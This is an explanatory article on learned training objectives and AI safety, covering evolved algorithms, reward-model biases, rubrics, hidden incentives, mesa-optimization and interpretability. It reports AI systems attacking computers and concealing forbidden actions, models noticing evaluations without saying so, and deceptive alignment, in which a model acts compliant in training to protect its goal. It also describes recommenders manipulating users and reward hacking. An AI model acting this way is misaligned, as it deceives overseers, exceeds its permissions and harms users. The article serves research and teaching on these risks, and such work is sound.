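Another problem is that evolved code often contains parts that don't matter. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, to improve counterfactual regret minimization, a method for solving games such as poker. The method plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, then favours actions with high regret. Its final answer is an average of its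 strategies, and *exploitability* measures how much players could gain by deviating from it.

The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, which had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games among the methods compared. The researchers then removed its mechanisms one at a time. The table shows the typical exploitability after each removal as a multiple of the full program's.

| Mechanism removed | Four games used in the search | 14 other games |
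|---|---|---|
| Tracking of volatility | 7 | 1.07 |
| Boosting of new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Different discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| Averaging that starts only after 500 rounds | 180,000 | 101 |

Volatility tracking, which gave the algorithm its name, hardly mattered on new games. Li, Schultz and colleagues wrote a simpler version that kept only the last three mechanisms. Compared with the full algorithm, its exploitability was six times as high on the games used in the search but 24 percent lower on new games. They had to decide for themselves what to keep, and they ran the search only once, so another run might have produced different mechanisms.

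Even their account of the simpler version needs correcting. In round t, the algorithm multiplies old negative regrets by t^(−0.1)/(t^(−0.1) + 1). The researchers write that this multiplier "rapidly decays toward zero", but it falls only from 0.50 to 0.33 over 1,000 rounds. Old negative regrets do disappear quickly, because the algorithm at least halves them every round. A reader can check this in a minute, which would be impossible with a network.

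The delay of 500 rounds may suit only runs of about 1,000 rounds, the length of all the tests. Li, Ge and colleagues found a similar problem with fixed constants in their own programs. They tested four of the evolved SAC programs on eight other tasks each. One with fixed step thresholds beat the ordinary algorithm on only two tasks, while the other three did so on six or seven. The programs that transferred well used schedules that depended on the fraction of training completed, or thresholds that adjusted to the size of recent errors.

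Explaining why a mechanism helps is harder still. The optimizer in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) combines Adam's scaling with sign-based updates like Lion's, which the search found independently. It leaves out Adam's correction for averages that start at zero, but it begins training with small learning rates. The paper suggests that the small learning rates do the same job as the correction, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

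Searches don't always converge on a common idea that people could learn from. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules with Fixed Depth* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) found formulas that beat tuned standard optimizers in 25 of 30 small experiments, but the formulas shared no single form. Each run lasted only ten passes through the data, and the highest learning rate tried for Adam was 0.0001, a tenth of its usual default, so some of the formulas may have won simply by taking larger steps.

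Readable code still helps a lot when something goes wrong. In Li, Ge and colleagues' experiments, evolution improved SAC on the Ant task by only 1.4 percent. The researchers could not tell from the score alone whether the task was hard or the search had failed. They then read the best program and found that three of its five parts had not changed and that it still used squared error, which almost every other successful program had replaced. They concluded that the search had explored too little and restarted it from stronger code, and the gain rose to 27 percent. Luo had no such code to read when DiscoRL's rule failed at Pong.

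## What does an unreadable training objective mean for safety?

Chatbot developers already train on objectives that nobody can read. They want helpful and harmless answers, but no one can write a formula for that, so they fit a network to people's judgements and use its score as the reward. This network, the *reward model*, is the most widely used learned objective.

### A score fitted to judgements

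To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the predicted chance is 73 percent. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of

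−log P(preferred answer over rejected answer)

In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. After the fitting, an algorithm such as PPO trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

In meta-learning, an outer loop selects a loss by how well models trained on it perform. A reward model is fitted to recorded judgements without an outer loop, so its scores have a meaning that a meta-learned loss lacks. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred is 73 percent. But fitting the judgements well doesn't guarantee that models trained on the reward will perform well.

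Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers to a prompt. The reward model correctly gives 9,999 decent ones a score of 2, and wrongly gives one terrible answer a score of 8. If someone checks the model on random pairs of answers, the terrible one appears in only one pair in 5,000, so the model looks nearly perfect. The chatbot's training, however, searches for high scores. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

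π₀ · exp(r/β)

where π₀ is the answer's original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If all the answers were equally likely at first, the terrible one ends up with a probability of 4 percent at β = 1 and 94 percent at β = 0.5. An error too rare to affect the accuracy figures can therefore dominate the trained chatbot.

### Scoring an entire vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the single-token answers that reward models score highest and lowest. They tested ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

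The table shows some of the results for two reward models from the same developer.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for violent crimes, slurs, "Hitler" | Fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

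("Sonder" is a word from 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) Christian and colleagues think the lowest scores differ because the models were trained with different priorities, the first mostly penalizing harmful content and the second malformed answers. The second model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. The likely reason is that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the answers people rejected, because many of those answers were hateful. The network would then have learned to penalize the word as well as the hatred.

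Other patterns were less visible but may matter as much:

- **Common words scored higher.** This held in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, it still held in five. Reward models start out as ordinary language models, and the researchers suspect that a preference for frequent words carries over.
- **The base model left its mark.** Models that ranked close together on the leaderboard gave similar scores, but sharing a base model made the scores slightly more similar still.
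- **Scores separated good words better than bad ones.** In eight of ten models, the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only in five models. Christian and colleagues worry that asking raters which answer is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers from dangerous ones.

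The models' scores were also on very different scales. The average score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another, which is harmless because only differences between scores within a model matter. But in a third model, the variance of the scores was below 0.001. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that model would barely distinguish most items in the vocabulary from each other, so its scores probably don't have the usual meaning.

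One-word answers are unusual, and a bias against a word in isolation may not affect how a model scores a full paragraph. The researchers found similar biases in longer sequences with a search that changes a few tokens at a time, but they could no longer test every answer, because a Llama-based model has more than 16 billion possible answers of just two tokens. For single tokens, though, the method shows how a reward model scores every possible answer, much as a plot shows the values of a loss with two inputs. Anyone can judge the ranking because the items are words. DiscoRL's update rule has no outputs that people can judge this way.

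### Do written rubrics help?

Some developers instead write their criteria down in a *rubric*, a list that assigns points to each criterion. A language model acts as judge and checks an answer against each item. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to seek medical help and 3 for listing the warning signs, and subtract 4 for citing an invented source.

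Under this rubric, an answer that tells the user to seek help, lists the warning signs and invents a source gets 4 points. One that only tells the user to seek help gets 5. If an engineer raises the score for listing the warning signs to 5 points, the first answer gets 6, more than the second. Anyone with the rubric can work out before training that the new weights reward inventing a source if that helps to list the signs. To find the same problem in a reward model, someone would have to think of testing for it.

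The judge is still a network, and nobody can read how it decides that an answer lists the warning signs. But that question is narrow enough for a person to check against the answer. A single overall score is much harder to check, because a person who disagrees with it can't tell which consideration the network got wrong. With a rubric, people can read what the developers asked for and check the network's judgments one at a time. Training will still produce wordings that the judge wrongly accepts, and it won't reward anything the rubric leaves out.

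### Incentives that an outer loop can uncover

A reward model's flaws come mostly from its data and its base model. An outer loop can cause a different problem, even when the performance measure is a simple, fixed formula. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its designers want it to raise its score only by predicting better, but it can also do so by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

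Ordinary training usually doesn't use the second route. Each gradient step is based on the error for the current user, without including any effect on who visits next week. The incentive exists, but the learner never acts on it, so Krueger and colleagues call it *hidden*. An outer loop that compares learners over a longer period can reveal it.

They built simple tests for this. In one, a forecaster predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the intended predictions are 0 and 0. But whenever the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended forecaster has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A forecaster that always predicts 0 and 0.6 has an error of only 1.36, all from the second number. Gradient descent doesn't lead to this strategy, because the slope of the current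 error always pushes the second prediction back to 0.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. The researchers told the agent to care only about the current reward, so it should always defect. (Cooperation sounds nicer, but here it stands for any behaviour that sacrifices the present to influence the future.)

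Without an outer loop, the standard learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes all the learning rates. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. More frequent copying also made failures more common.

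This is partly because the outer loop measures performance over a longer period. When the researchers used a different outer loop, which maximized total reward over a set number of steps, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. Population-based training caused cooperation even when it looked at a single step. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier move. Such a correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In three of five runs, ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

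The researchers also simulated a recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and shifted the mix of users more quickly. Among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, those using population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but among less accurate learners, they caused less.

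A remedy called *context swapping* rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any manipulation. It reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the normal level in most settings, but didn't work in the simulated recommender.

These experiments show that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how common it is, because the designers built the opportunity for manipulation into every environment. Population-based training also copies the learners' parameters directly, so it has more control than an outer loop that adjusts only a loss. But the outer loop in these experiments tuned a single learning rate, while a loss network gives an outer loop hundreds or thousands of numbers that could encode a preference.

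In the forecasting test, for example, such a preference could take the form of the loss (ŷ − y − 0.6)² for the second number. An outer loop that scored whole runs would favour this loss over squared error because it leads the forecaster to predict 0.6. Someone reading the formula would notice the 0.6 and ask what it is for. If the loss were a network with two inputs, a plot would show the shifted minimum. If the network had twenty inputs and the shift appeared only for certain combinations of them, an engineer would probably notice only the better scores.

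The risk depends on whether the base learner can affect its own future data, as recommenders and chatbots can when they keep learning from their users. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs can't do this, and a game-playing agent can't affect the next game after a reset.

### Inner alignment with an unknown objective

Even a perfect objective might produce a model that pursues something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, set out the best-known version of this argument. In the paper, a *base optimizer*, such as gradient descent, searches for a model that does well on the *base objective*. The model is a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for plans or actions that do well on an objective of its own, the *mesa-objective*.

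The argument has three main steps:

1. Training may produce mesa-optimizers. On varied tasks, a general search procedure can work better and take up less room in the network than a separate habit for every situation.
2. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, because training selects for behaviour and many objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training data.
3. A capable model with the wrong objective is more dangerous than one that merely makes mistakes, since it may pursue that objective competently in new situations.

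Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green. An agent that seeks exits and one that seeks green things will score the same unless a maze contains another green object, such as a chair. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change its objective. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

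The paper separates *outer alignment*, which means matching the base objective to what people want, from *inner alignment*, which means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Both comparisons assume that people know the base objective. If the written reward is "1 for reaching the exit" and an auditor finds the agent walking up to green chairs, the auditor can rule out the reward as the cause and concentrate on the training mazes and the agent.

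If a network provided the training signal, the auditor has another possible cause to check. That signal may have favoured green, perhaps because every exit was green in meta-training too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design a network's training process but not the mechanisms it produces. With a learned objective, developers no longer design all of the training process either.

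The auditor still has the meta-objective, but it explains less. The auditor might learn from it that agents trained with the learned rule reached the exit in 99 percent of the meta-training mazes, but both an exit-seeking and a green-seeking agent would have done so. The auditor could then train a second agent in the same mazes with a hand-written rule such as PPO. If that agent also walks up to green chairs, the mazes are probably the cause. If it doesn't, the learned rule is the most likely cause. Because agents differ by chance, the auditor would need several runs with each rule, and for a large model each run could cost as much as the original training.

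Designers can make this easier by limiting what the learned component receives. DiscoRL's rule, for example, never receives the screen, so it cannot directly favour green, whatever its weights are.

### Would outer loops design advanced AI?

These worries matter most if outer loops end up designing the learning algorithms of very capable systems. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this is unlikely. He considers a scenario in which people write an outer algorithm, that algorithm does most of the design work, and the result is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level abilities in every area) that runs by itself and that its makers don't understand. He expects at least one of these elements to be missing.

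The first argument is that automated search suits programs that are quick to run but too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, which have to capture the shapes and colours of thousands of objects. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and rest on a few simple principles. People had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and Byrnes thought meta-learning mostly tuned the adjustable numbers in human designs. Any exceptions, Byrnes added, had "tellingly" not led to state-of-the-art results.

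Time is the second obstacle. If a learning algorithm needs months to build up knowledge of the world from scratch, an outer loop that restarts it for every trial will complete very few trials. Rather than wait, programmers would look at each result and fix the algorithm themselves. They could save time by carrying the knowledge over from one version to the next, but then they would have to design how the system stores it. That design already determines much of how the system works.

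An outer loop could instead supply the knowledge along with the ability to extend it. Byrnes sees two difficulties with this. First, a system that already understands a textbook would be under little pressure to learn how to learn from one. Second, the outer algorithm would have to be good at building up knowledge, so programmers could keep running it and wouldn't need a second learning algorithm inside it. Byrnes calls this the weakest part of the case analysis.

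The last argument is about speed. A search over neural networks finds algorithms that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. If the best algorithm has to sort a list or look something up in memory, a network can do this, but much more slowly than ordinary code that uses the chip's own instructions. Byrnes expects the slowdown to reach several orders of magnitude.

DiscoRL's record on Atari makes it the kind of exception that Byrnes had not seen in 2021. It also weakens the point about time, because the outer loop adjusted the rule while the agents were still learning, and the result was not slow compared with MuZero. But learning an Atari game is a far smaller job than learning about the world, and people still designed much of the system, so at most part of the design came from the outer loop.

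The history of learned optimizers fits Byrnes's view better. VeLO left the most design choices to the outer loop and failed on large models, while Celo2, which returns more of those choices to human designers, works on much larger ones.

Language models that write training algorithms as code fit neither side of Byrnes's comparison between opaque search and human engineering. They automate the design, but they produce a program that a compiler can speed up and a person can read. If this approach keeps improving, machines could do most of the design work without producing inscrutable training rules, although sometimes no one will have understood the code even when it is readable.

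Large language models come closest to the case Byrnes was least sure about. Gradient descent gives them a great deal of knowledge, and in-context learning lets them add to it. Byrnes knew GPT-3 could learn this way but doubted that it would be enough for AGI. No one wrote the learning algorithm these models use within a prompt, so inscrutable learning may arise inside models trained on a readable loss, even if no one tries to meta-learn a training rule.

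Byrnes took no position on which route would be safer. Hand-designed learning algorithms have serious inner alignment problems too.

### Inspecting the trained model instead

An auditor who can't read the objective could instead examine the model it produced. If people fully understood the trained model, understanding the loss would matter much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal of interpretability research as an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

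The two best-known teams working on this have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but that this had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help safety within about 18 months.

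Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

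One of the more successful tools translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first describes a list of the model's internal activations in words, and the second tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the recovered activations match the originals.

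Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. These cases are relevant to deceptive alignment, which depends on a model detecting when it is being watched. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Auditors that used the method did better than those that didn't, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. This suggests that an auditor might also find a problem without understanding the training objective.

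The tool's own training objective is readable, and it doesn't guarantee that descriptions are true. It rewards a description if the second copy can recover the activations from it, even if the description is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

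Some researchers are more optimistic about a complete understanding. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of the neuron responses had one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Many responses that seemed to mix unrelated things turned out to be natural extensions of one thing. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a follow-up from the same company, Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*).

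Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because someone can label nearly every neuron without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

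Labelled neurons would help less with a learned loss or update rule than with a chatbot. People care about a chatbot's answer, so explaining how the network produced it is useful by itself. Explaining a single training update is much less useful.

Investigators who want to find the cause of a behaviour also have to examine how the model was trained. If a reward model supplied the training signal, they can use it to rescore a chatbot's old answers and check whether the unwanted ones scored higher. If a rubric was used, they can see which criterion earned the points. A learned update rule such as DiscoRL's doesn't score individual answers or actions, so they would have to change the rule or the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour came back.
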